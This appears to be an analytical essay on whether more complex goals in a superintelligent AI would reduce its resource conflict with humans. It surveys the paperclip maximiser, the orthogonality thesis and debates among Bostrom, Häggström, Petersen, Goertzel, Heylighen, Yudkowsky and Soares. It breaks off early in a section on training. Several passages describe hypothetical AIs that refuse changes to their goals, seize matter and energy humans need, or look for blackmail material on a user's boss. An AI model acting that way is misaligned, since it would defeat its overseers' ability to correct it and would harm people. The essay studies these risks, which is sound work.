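# Goal complexity in advanced AI and its relation to resource conflict with humans

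## The question and what counts as a complex goal

The complexity of an advanced AI's goals depends on how many distinct things it wants for their own sake and how long a full description of those things would be. Interest in goal complexity comes from a worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A superintelligence that wanted one simple thing without limit might take the energy, matter, land and computing power that humans need. Writers on AI disagree about whether a superintelligence would want only one thing, and whether one with many wants would leave more resources for everyone else.

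The standard example of the simple case is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in print in 2003. Without any hostility to humans, it can turn the things they depend on into paperclips or machines that make paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) discusses it along with two other imaginary AIs, one that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human-like values. A narrow optimiser is an agent that pursues one simple final goal without limit.

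Many people who hear of the paperclip maximiser object that a truly intelligent system would want something better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer one version of this objection in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes, their stand-in for paperclips, would get bored of making them. They reply that boredom is a human trait which an AI would by default lack, and that an AI which did get bored would not be bored by the same things as people. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a more ambitious version, in which the AI thinks its paperclip goal over, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life.

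The objection contains two claims. The first is that a more intelligent system comes to want more things, and more interesting ones. The second is that a system with these richer goals competes less with humans for resources. People tend to make the claims together, probably because a system with broad interests sounds civilised and therefore safe. But an argument for one does not support the other, because the first is about how minds acquire their goals and the second is about how much of the world a given set of goals uses up.

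Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to have complex goals, but they do not expect that complexity to reduce conflict with humans. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, they picture a young superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which it could best fulfil by keeping today's humans happy, alive and free. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the same source, they argue that a messier set of goals is more likely to include at least one that nothing can fully satisfy. Strictly speaking, they do not accept the claim that intelligence enriches goals either. They expect many goals because of how developers train AI systems, and would expect them whether or not that claim is true.

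The reverse combination is just as coherent. An engineer might reject the first claim, thinking that intelligence doesn't change a system's goals, but accept the second. She would therefore want developers to deliberately build in a wide range of values, hoping that some of them would restrain the others or would include people.

### Final goals, utility and conflict

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a person who learns carpentry because she needs a table, while her neighbour learns it because he enjoys carpentry. Their behaviour may look identical for months. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which most people do although hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

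Goal complexity here refers only to final goals, not instrumental ones. The distinction matters because any capable agent acquires many instrumental goals. A paperclip maximiser would want iron ore, smelters, power stations, reliable computers and perhaps the goodwill of whoever runs the mines. An observer might think it had wide interests, although it would want all of these things only to make paperclips. Pursuing many different things is therefore weak evidence of having varied final goals.

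A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The post *non superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* models the paperclip maximiser as an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips in the universe. In symbols,

U = k × N,

where N is the number of paperclips and k is any positive constant. The size of k makes no difference to what the agent does, since doubling every score leaves the order of outcomes as it was. An agent with many final goals can have a utility function too, for instance

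U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures how well one want is doing and each w gives the weight of that want against the rest. So the fact that an agent's preferences boil down to a single number does not mean that it wants a single thing. The weights set the rates at which it would give up some of one thing for more of another.

Two parties are in a resource conflict when they want to use the same resources in ways that exclude each other. Two agents that both want to know the digits of pi don't conflict over the digits, because one calculation can serve them both, but they could easily conflict over computers if each also wants them for something else. A resource conflict can occur without hostility. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees, whose habitat humans destroy mainly because humans want land and wood, even though many of those same humans like chimpanzees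 and try to protect them. A resource conflict can also occur without fighting, since the parties may split the resource or trade for it instead of going to war over it.

An agent with a rich set of final goals still needs resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* lists a paperclip maximiser, a diamond maximiser, a superintelligence that wants one button held down for as long as possible, and one that wants an intergalactic civilisation full of happy beings. All of them would want to move matter and energy efficiently. The last has by far the richest goal, and might need as much of both as any of the others.

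### The orthogonality thesis and its caveat

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Some philosophers require more than this for "rationality", such as responding properly to moral reasons, but Bostrom accepted that an agent could fall short of that standard and still be extremely intelligent.

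Bostrom's thesis is about what could exist, and it leaves open what engineers are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the argument for caution about AI for often moving from the first to the second without justification. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. His remark that simple goals would be easier to build seems to apply to an AI whose designers write out its goal explicitly. Yudkowsky and Soares instead discuss systems trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network step by step to improve its score. They hold that the only preferences gradient descent instils unusually easily are complex, weird and unintended.

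Bostrom added the caveat that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would take a lot of memory. The system would also need processing power, and perhaps some intelligence, to connect them to its decisions.

The caveat rules out one corner of the graph, where systems of low intelligence would have complex goals. It partly supports the claim that intelligence enriches goals, because intelligence raises the limit on how complex a system's goals can be. If some process picked each system's goals at random from all those it could hold, more intelligent systems would on average have more complex goals. But intelligence doesn't raise the minimum, and a superintelligence can hold a simple goal as easily as a thermostat can. Nothing in the caveat would cause an intelligent system that already aims to make paperclips to adopt a more complex goal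 instead, as the objection requires. Whether something else could cause this, such as reflection or knowledge of moral facts, is a separate dispute.

### Four properties that go by one name

People who call a set of goals complex may mean that an agent with those goals wants many distinct things. Two things are distinct here if the agent could have plenty of one and still lack the other. The count is always somewhat arbitrary, since "a good life" can be described as one want or as fifty, but a human wants so many more things than a paperclip maximiser that the method of counting hardly matters when comparing them.

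Or they may mean how long a full description of the goal would be. Mathematicians measure this as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a thing in some fixed language. Goals with more wants usually take longer to describe, but not always. An agent that wants one of each coin numbered from one to a million has a million wants, but its goal fits in a sentence. A single want can also need a long description. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humour as a complicated property of good jokes that human brains happen to compute. An AI that wanted only good jokes could be as single-minded as a paperclip maximiser, but a description of its goal would have to include a good part of the human sense of humour.

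A third property is reach, meaning how much of space and time the goals cover. Bostrom's sand counter and paperclip maximiser each have a single, short goal, but the two goals differ in reach about as much as any two could. The sand counter's goal covers one island, while the paperclip maximiser's covers its whole future light cone, which is every place and time its actions could ever affect.

Goals also differ in satiability. A satiable goal gains little or nothing from resources beyond some amount, while an open-ended goal always gains at least a little from more. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but once there she stops thinking about oxygen and does not stockpile canisters. Yudkowsky and Soares use oxygen as their example of a satiable preference and contrast it with wealth, pleasant experiences and the good opinion of others, which they think satiate less.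 Some AI preferences may be satiable too. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider granting an AI's unintended wants when doing so means giving up little, because a refusal can needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

A satiable goal can still require vast resources, however. An agent might stop gaining from more resources only once it has a whole galaxy to itself, and the satiability of its goal would then not help anyone on Earth. Satiability also differs from reach. An agent that calculates pi does not care about any particular place, but it can always use another computer because there is always another digit to calculate.

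The definition of goal complexity at the start of this section covers the first two properties, number and length. The demand for resources depends much more directly on reach and satiability. Anyone who argues that complex goals will make an AI less likely to conflict with humans over resources must therefore show that an agent with more wants, or with wants that take longer to describe, would also want less of the world or be satisfied sooner.

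### Levels of goal complexity

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses "goal complexity" in a different sense. It proposes goal complexity as one of four dimensions on which regulators could compare AI agents, along with autonomy, efficacy and generality. The levels run from GC.0, for an entity that pursues no goal and so is not an agent, to GC.5. A GC.1 agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and a GC.2 agent pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions. A GC.3 agent can break a complex goal into subgoals. A GC.4 agent can balance and sequence many subgoals that may themselves be hard. A GC.5 agent can also generate its own goal structures without limit and interpret vague instructions.

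AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, received a goal complexity rating of GC.2 because it has one aim and needs long sequences of moves to reach it. ChatGPT-3.5 received GC.3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and Waymo's self-driving car received GC.4.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of goal complexity mostly measures how hard a goal is to pursue. They compare a goal to a maze, which is more complex if it has more steps and more choices at each junction. They rank turning off a light below finding a life partner, and suggest using the length of the plan a task requires as a practical proxy, judged against what humans typically need. A Waymo car's main goal is to bring passengers safely to their destination, and it gets a high grade because of the route planning, obstacle avoidance and traffic rules involved, much of which is instrumental.

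Some parts of the account concern a goal's content. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a goal as more complex if it combines several criteria, such as a drone's goal of searching as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. In a footnote, they offer Kolmogorov complexity as one way to make the notion exact. But the levels describe what an agent can do with a goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would easily meet every condition of GC.4, since it would have to balance and sequence an enormous number of subgoals, and it might well meet those of GC.5, even though its final goal would still be simple.

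Regulators have good reason to measure a system's ability to handle difficult goals, because a system that can manage long plans is harder to check, whatever its goals are. But defining goal complexity as this ability can mislead people in the debate about paperclips. More capable systems then have more complex goals more or less by definition, so the claim that intelligence makes goals more complex looks proven, even though nobody has learned anything about what those goals are.

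### Goals as programs

Psychology offers a better way to describe a goal's content. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, treat a goal as a short computer program that reads a record of what an agent did and returns a score. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated 98 of these games by hand into a small formal language. Every program in this language has a preferences section, which describes the play, and a section of scoring rules. Set-up instructions and conditions that end the game are optional.

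The language has words for relations between objects, such as one thing being in or on another, and for order in time. A game of throwing balls into a bin is written as a sequence in which the player holds a ball, the ball flies through the air, and the ball ends up in the bin. Davidson and colleagues used this language to measure how human goals are put together, and found 126 distinct structures across the games. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and half of the 126 appeared only once.

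A goal written this way has a countable length. The length depends on the language, as it does with Kolmogorov complexity. "Ball" is one word in the bedroom language but would take pages to define in terms of atoms. We can compare two agents fairly as long as both sets of goals use the same vocabulary.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to write an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a well-formed program, and suggest that it may take a distribution of programs. They also left out games that were unclear or too complex to model. Their 98 programs therefore probably make human goals look tidier than they are.

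They also built a generator that writes new games by random mutation and recombination, guided by a measure of human-likeness learned from the 98 examples. A hundred people then rated a sample of games. When the generated games came from the same regions of program space as the human ones, raters found no significant difference between the two on any of seven qualities, including fun and creativity. Generated games from outside those regions were harder to understand and less human-like, and their parts sometimes did not belong together. This bears a little on the link between intelligence and rich goals, because the generator has nothing like general intelligence but produces thousands of elaborate goals. However, it does not pursue any of them, and it had human games to learn from. The result is therefore evidence about how easily elaborate goals can arise, but it does not show which ones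 a mind would adopt.

### Four agents compared

Comparing four agents makes the four properties easier to tell apart. The first agent below is the paperclip maximiser. The second wants one particular car kept red, an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. The third is an ordinary human, and the fourth is an imaginary AI with 200 wants that no human shares.

| Agent | Number of things wanted | Length of description | Reach | Satiable? |
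|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 1 | Very short | Everything it can ever affect | No |
| Agent that wants one car kept red | 1 | Very short | One car, over a long time | Almost entirely |
| Human | Many, with no agreed list | Very long | Mostly nearby and within a lifetime or two, with exceptions | Some wants are, others are not |
| Agent with 200 alien wants | 200 | Long | Unknown | Unknown |

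Written as a program, the goal of maximising paperclips needs a test for whether something is a paperclip and a rule that awards one point for each. The goal of keeping a car red needs a test for redness, a way to identify the car and a condition that the test holds at all times. Suppose each program is about ten symbols long. The two agents then have the same number of goals, of about the same length, but the billionth paperclip is worth as much to the maximiser as the first, while the other agent can almost fully achieve its goal by painting the car and locking it in a garage.

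If the paint and the garage make it 99.9% likely that the car stays red, everything else in the universe can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. The goal therefore counts as satiable, though it is only nearly satisfied. But the agent has no other use for its time, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it could still spend extra energy checking the colour and guarding against anyone who might repaint the car. How much the remaining 0.1% matters depends on what the agent must give up to pursue it.

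Humans are the hardest to score. Nobody has a full list of human final goals, let alone a program for them, and the 126 structures that Davidson and colleagues found came from games in a single room. Human goals also vary in how far they extend. Most people care chiefly about their families, their surroundings and their own lifetimes, but some work for a future they will never see. A person who has enough air and food may keep wanting to improve the world as long as she sees easy ways to do it.

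The 200 alien wants would take about 2,200 symbols, at ten for each want and one more for its weight against the others, and somewhat fewer if they share parts. The agent is therefore far more complex than the paperclip maximiser, with more wants and a longer description, but this does not fill in the two blank cells of the table. If 5 megawatts of power is enough to satisfy each want completely, the whole set needs 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, which humans could probably spare. If one of the 200 were instead a wish for as many paperclips as possible, the agent would still have 200 wants and a description of about the same length, but it would have a use for every reactor on Earth.

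## Whether intelligence by itself leads to richer aspirations

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Anyone who thinks that intelligence enriches goals therefore has to identify what in an intelligent mind enriches them. Different writers point to the mind's ability to reflect on its own goals, a widening of what it cares about, its need to judge what is relevant, or its curiosity and love of new and beautiful things.

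### Reflection on goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who warn of AI catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that superintelligent AI will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. When they claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given goal. A system with only instrumental intelligence does not evaluate whether its goal is worth having. Müller and Cannon think a generally intelligent system would, because humans do. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that aim and give it up, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far greater intellect could not do the same.

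Müller and Cannon use an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a computer with the goal of playing the best possible chess works out that it needs more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival. To reach these conclusions, the computer has to consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think this broadly would not also question its own goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. On the usual account, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They find it arbitrary that the same program apparently cannot conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

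The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Müller and Cannon had listed four ways to deny that reflection would make an AI behave better: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able but not inclined to, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. Häggström argues that a superintelligence can reflect on its goals by definition, since humans can. He also argues that it would act on any goals it revised, because in AI theory a system's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design, but he argues that it would rarely revise them.

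Suppose someone asks a paperclip maximiser whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can only judge the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. Häggström calls this goal integrity and counts it among the instrumental goals that almost any capable agent would have.

He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems might capture the paperclip maximiser and threaten to destroy it, along with every paperclip it finds, unless it adopts the same goal. In return, the captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because agreeing would result in more paperclips. But the captor chooses the new goal, and a captor with simple goals could just as easily make a complex agent's goals simpler.

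Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ example by distinguishing the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. The program can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, but if "utility" means games of Go won, it will conclude that the claim is false. Similarly, a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

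The obvious objection is that "utility" might have a meaning that does not depend on the agent's goal. Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch, he answered that an AI that did so had never really been a paperclip maximiser. That answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the dispute.

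Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could think about its goals, but all their evidence that this would change the goals comes from humans. They note that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. A person who gives up counting sand probably does so because she also wants friends, or some use for her talents. An agent with one clear goal has no such conflict. Human experience therefore suggests that reflection rearranges the wants a mind already has, and gives little reason to think it can produce many wants from one.

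Even if reflection did lead to moral truth, that truth might be simple. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom in which only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A superintelligence that discovered this and acted on it would have replaced one simple, open-ended goal with another. It would turn all the matter it could into whatever arrangement gives the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would convert them too.

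### Learning what a goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts instead from how vague most goals are. Even an AI told to "maximise paperclips" would need to know whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip still counts if nobody has any paper to hold together. Programmers cannot settle all such questions in advance, so an AI with a goal of any complexity has to learn what the goal is.

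Petersen proposes that an AI could learn its final goal by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well its beliefs and possible goals fit together. This seems impossible because any standard the AI used to judge possible goals would itself be its real final goal. Petersen thinks coherence avoids this problem because it can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal. He sees something similar in a value-learning method that Bostrom discusses, in which an AI estimates how likely each of many possible utility functions is to be the right one and acts on their weighted average.

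Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that a paperclip must be able to hold paper and a 30% chance that the right shape is enough. With a given amount of steel, it can make one million working clips, which count under both readings, or ten million tiny ones that hold nothing. The working clips have an expected score of one million and the tiny ones 0.3 × 10 million = 3 million, so the AI makes the tiny ones. Being unsure about the goal does not protect anyone if an unlikely reading takes far fewer resources to satisfy. The AI might do better by learning more first, but that depends on the criterion it uses to decide which utility function is right, and Petersen agrees that nobody knows how to specify that criterion.

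Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. He argues that a coherent agent cooperates with its future selves and does not work against them. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman who lacks this coherence, Hortense, who cares nothing about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money, she books surgery without proper anaesthetic for a Tuesday, and must then stop her later self from cancelling when the day comes. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants. Petersen also extends the chain backwards, arguing that a paperclip maximiser should see its human designers as predecessors and treat their reasons for wanting paperclips as relevant to its own goal. The designers' goals grew out of other people's. He thinks an AI that tries to make all these goals cohere is plausibly reasoning ethically.

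The backward step is the weakest. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then carry those goals out, but it has no matching reason to carry out its predecessors' goals. A woman can know exactly what career her parents wanted for her and choose another without being incoherent. The designers' intentions would matter to the AI if its goal already referred to them, but then the designers would have supplied the richness. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and he concedes that his argument does not cover a goal simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many paperclips as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size.

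### Growth of concern

Some writers expect minds to want different and better things as they become more capable. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Ben Goertzel, who was developing general-purpose AI, debated this with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, which studied its safety. Goertzel said the orthogonality thesis might be true in principle, but that what matters is which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. His "Interdependency Thesis" holds that in practice a system's level of intelligence strongly affects which final goals it is likely to have. He thought a superintelligence very unlikely to want to fill the cosmos with Mickey Mice. He also doubted Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that only calculates pi. Since that task does not need superintelligence, he expected such a system to lose its original goal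 on contact with the real world and end up with a less idiotic one.

Muehlhauser could not see why a system would judge its own final goal stupid, especially when keeping the goal helps achieve it. He suggested talking about "optimisation power", an agent's ability to bring about what it prefers in many different environments. A powerful optimiser with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, would be very good at solving it. Goertzel replied that describing a superhuman mind as an optimiser might be like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power". He admitted that his intuitions were much stronger than his arguments, and thought the same was true of Muehlhauser.

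A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that some humans already devote themselves to pi, inventing new algorithms for it, proving theorems about it and building supercomputers to calculate it. An agent can apply all its intelligence to a simple goal, so Goertzel's reason for thinking a superintelligence would drop the pi goal fails. His wider claim that intelligence and good goals tend to go together in practice could still be true, but something would have to cause this, and he does not say what in the dialogue.

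His later work suggests that the cause is upbringing. His 2016 paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes two theses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. According to the Value Learning Thesis, if people interact with an AGI to teach it human values as its intelligence rises towards the human level, it will probably adopt those values genuinely. According to the Value Evolution Thesis, an AGI that starts with human-like values and repeatedly modifies itself will end up with roughly the same values as a population of humans who gradually raise their own intelligence. In both theses, people supply the rich values at the start.

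In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel applies an argument by another AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, to the question of whether AGIs would adopt human values. Loosemore argues that an AI that badly misread human intentions would fail its early tests long before it became dangerous. This is a good reason to expect a dangerous AI to understand what people want. But a system can understand what people want, and pass tests because of it, without wanting any of the same things.

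The biologist Michael Levin measures the growth of concern by a system's "cognitive light cone", the largest region of space and time that its goals can cover. A bacterium seeks nearby sugar over the next few minutes, while a human can work for people on another continent or for events after her own death. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Levin and colleagues (2022) connect the size of this region to care, by which they mean concern to relieve stress. They argue that care drives intelligence, since an agent that is concerned about more must be able to solve more problems. They recommend the bodhisattva's vow to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life as a design principle for AI.

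A cognitive light cone measures only how far an agent's goals reach, and a paperclip maximiser already has the largest one that physics allows. It also cares in a thin sense, since it works to remove every difference between the world as it is and a world full of paperclips. The advice Doctor, Levin and colleagues give developers may be good, but it doesn't show that an AI left to itself would come to care about anyone's welfare. An agent whose concern widened only in this thin sense would find uses for more of the world's matter and energy.

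### Relevance

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence cannot work without values, because a mind has to know what to ignore. A chess game lasts about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, so there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check all the possibilities in either case. The problem of picking out what is relevant without examining everything is called the frame problem.

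Heylighen thinks that an agent that judged everything by one rigid utility function would be overwhelmed by possibilities. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for example, it would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites and endless other threats. Animals avoid this problem with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, inner mechanisms that do the work of natural selection in advance. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, avoid the problem by absorbing the values in the human texts they learn from, so that sensible and decent continuations come up first. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to LLMs.

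If he is right, an intelligent agent needs many standards for judging its options, but these may not have to be final goals. They could be heuristics, or rules of thumb for picking out promising options, and his own example of chess suggests that heuristics are enough. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, and its only aim is to win. It copes with the enormous number of possible move sequences because it has learned which moves and positions are promising. This knowledge is very elaborate, but all of it serves to predict wins.

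Heylighen anticipates part of this objection. He says that most heuristics work only in one domain, and that the only one that works nearly everywhere is hill-climbing, which means taking whichever next step looks like an improvement. He adds that hill-climbing needs a value system that can judge each step in its context. But a hill-climbing agent judges a step by estimating whether it brings the agent closer to its goal. If befriending the manager of a mine raises the chance of a million extra paperclips from 50% to 60%, the friendship is worth 100,000 paperclips in expectation. The agent has to understand people quite well to calculate that, but it doesn't have to value friendship for its own sake.

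The disagreement comes partly from Heylighen's definition of values as systematic preferences, which covers both final goals and heuristics. On that definition, an intelligent agent does need many values, but we can infer little from this about its final goals. He describes vicarious selectors as proxies for one thing, biological fitness. He also denies that LLMs have goals of their own, since they take their goals from users. The human values they absorb filter their answers.

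Heylighen's case against the single-minded agent also has gaps. Such an agent would not have to deal with every obstacle, just as a mining company does not list every possible disaster before it opens a mine. Heylighen also says there is no chance that an LLM designing a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material. Yet he accepts that an LLM trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants developers to train in guardrails against this. In that case, the values the LLM absorbed would have failed to stop it from taking a harmful step towards an innocent goal. He also claims that an agent's many values keep each other in check, but this concerns how goals interact and needs separate treatment.

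Heylighen's biology suggests one way a mind could end up with rich final goals. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it dislikes the taste, not because it is trying to raise its fitness. Humans also came to want or avoid such proxies for fitness for their own sake, and a machine that acquires thousands of heuristics might come to want many things in the same way. Whether it does would depend on how it acquired them. AlphaZero shows that a system can have a huge stock of heuristics and still pursue a single aim.

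### Curiosity, novelty and beauty

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence must investigate the unknown but need not enjoy doing so. An agent that never investigated anything would miss facts it needed, which makes curiosity look like a better candidate for an aspiration that comes with intelligence. Elon Musk has suggested that a curious AI would keep humans around because they are interesting. But an agent can do the same investigating without curiosity by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before choosing.

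Suppose a paperclip maximiser can open one of two mines. The first is sure to yield enough ore for 100 million paperclips. The second has a 20% chance of yielding enough for 300 million and an 80% chance of yielding nothing, so on average it is worth 60 million. Without more information, the agent picks the first mine and gets 100 million. If it surveys the second mine before choosing, it has a 20% chance of finding the 300 million and can otherwise fall back on the first mine. Its expected total is then

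0.2 × 300 million + 0.8 × 100 million = 140 million.

The survey is worth up to 40 million paperclips to the agent, even though it will probably find nothing. An observer might think the agent was fascinated by geology.

Some discoveries are harder to plan for. A person might dig at an odd patch of soil for no good reason and find treasure, and it's hard to see how she could have calculated that digging was worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent could notice that such finds happen and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange squawking noises but investigating discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort. It could then improve the policy as it saw the results. They also doubt that human curiosity is especially effective. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor throws lightning bolts, and many students find the real physics of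 lightning dull although it is far more useful.

They treat novelty in a similar way. An agent that never tried anything new would get stuck with poor methods, but it can avoid this by weighing exploration against exploitation. In the textbook example, a player has a limited number of pulls on a row of levers that pay out different amounts. She does best by trying several levers and then using her remaining pulls on the best one.

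Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, with tastier cheesecake counting for more, and that has a billion galaxies to make it from. Because it cannot work out the tastiest recipe in advance, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind until the end of time. The search would use a billionth of its resources, so it would be worthwhile if it made the rest of the cheesecake tastier by more than about one part in a billion. During those first million years, the superintelligence would show more culinary invention than humans ever have, but it would stop inventing once the search ended.

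Mathematicians rely on a sense of beauty to make discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most human drives serve purposes that a mind could achieve in other ways. A sense of beauty presumably helps mathematicians guess which ideas will be fruitful, and an AI could learn to make such guesses without valuing beauty for its own sake.

### Why an agent would refuse a new goal

Someone might still hope to persuade the AI to add these feelings, since people who have them are glad that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares test this on an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Suppose that it can make 100 cubes as it is, and that with a desire for happiness added it would spend a tenth of its resources on being happy. It compares the two futures by the goal it has now:

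keep the present goal: 100 cubes
add happiness: 90 cubes

Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine an alien offering her a pill that would make her care about titanium cubes above all else. After taking it, she would beg not to be changed back, but this gives her no reason to take it now. Similarly, an AI that cares about cubes above all else would refuse to have its goals changed, even if it knew that its future self would be happier and glad of the change, because that gladness isn't what it values.

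The refusal doesn't depend on having only one goal. They also describe an AI with 200 strange wants, such as a liking for a non-human kind of symmetry and for code that uses memory elegantly. This AI would refuse too, because a desire for happiness would take resources from all 200, which is a loss judged by its current wants. The usefulness of curiosity wouldn't change this. An agent that already calculates the value of information would gain as little from a love of discovery as a driver would from a drug that made her love opening car doors.

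This reasoning works best for an agent with a fixed goal that it can state and calculate with, and writers in this tradition sometimes say they have such an agent in mind. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Louie Helm define an advanced AI's goal system as a utility function that assigns values to states of affairs. Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful. They use an AI that scores its plans this way as an illustration, not as a prediction of how the first superintelligence will work. They also accept that an LLM may come to want some of its useful strategies for their own sake.

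If a goal is vague, the comparison may have no definite answer. An AI that wants tasty cheesecake might wonder whether a beautiful cheesecake is a better one. If it decides that beauty counts, it may see this as working out what it wanted all along. Petersen is right that the line between clarifying a goal and replacing it is blurred, and an agent's original goal could grow until it has been replaced, without the agent ever agreeing to a new one.

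The agent also needs to know its own goals and have some control over how they change. A neural network in training has no separate place where its goal is written down, and training adjusts the network without its consent. An agent might even want its goals to change. People who wish they enjoyed opera sometimes take lessons, and an AI that wanted wider interests would welcome new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that such an AI already has the seed of those interests, and that their claim is about AIs without one.

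They suggest that an AI that starts out curious might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. This would make sense if curiosity were only a tool for finding things out. But an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse the replacement, as the cube maker refuses happiness, because by its present goals it would lose something it wants. Their reasoning therefore also implies, though they do not stress it, that an AI with many final goals by the time it could protect them would have as much reason to keep its curiosity as the cube maker has to do without it.

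## How training gives a system many goals

Any goals a large language model has come from its training, in which developers choose the text it learns from and reward some of its answers over others, without specifying the goals directly. An AI that already had many final goals would have reason to keep them, so it matters whether training tends to produce many goals or one. Training could produce many in two ways. Reward strengthens useful habits, some of which may become goals in themselves, and the model could also pick up some of the many different goals that people have in the text it learns from.

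### How a useful habit becomes a want

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe an AI's behaviour, whether or not it feels anything. In *Learning to Want*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they say an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change.

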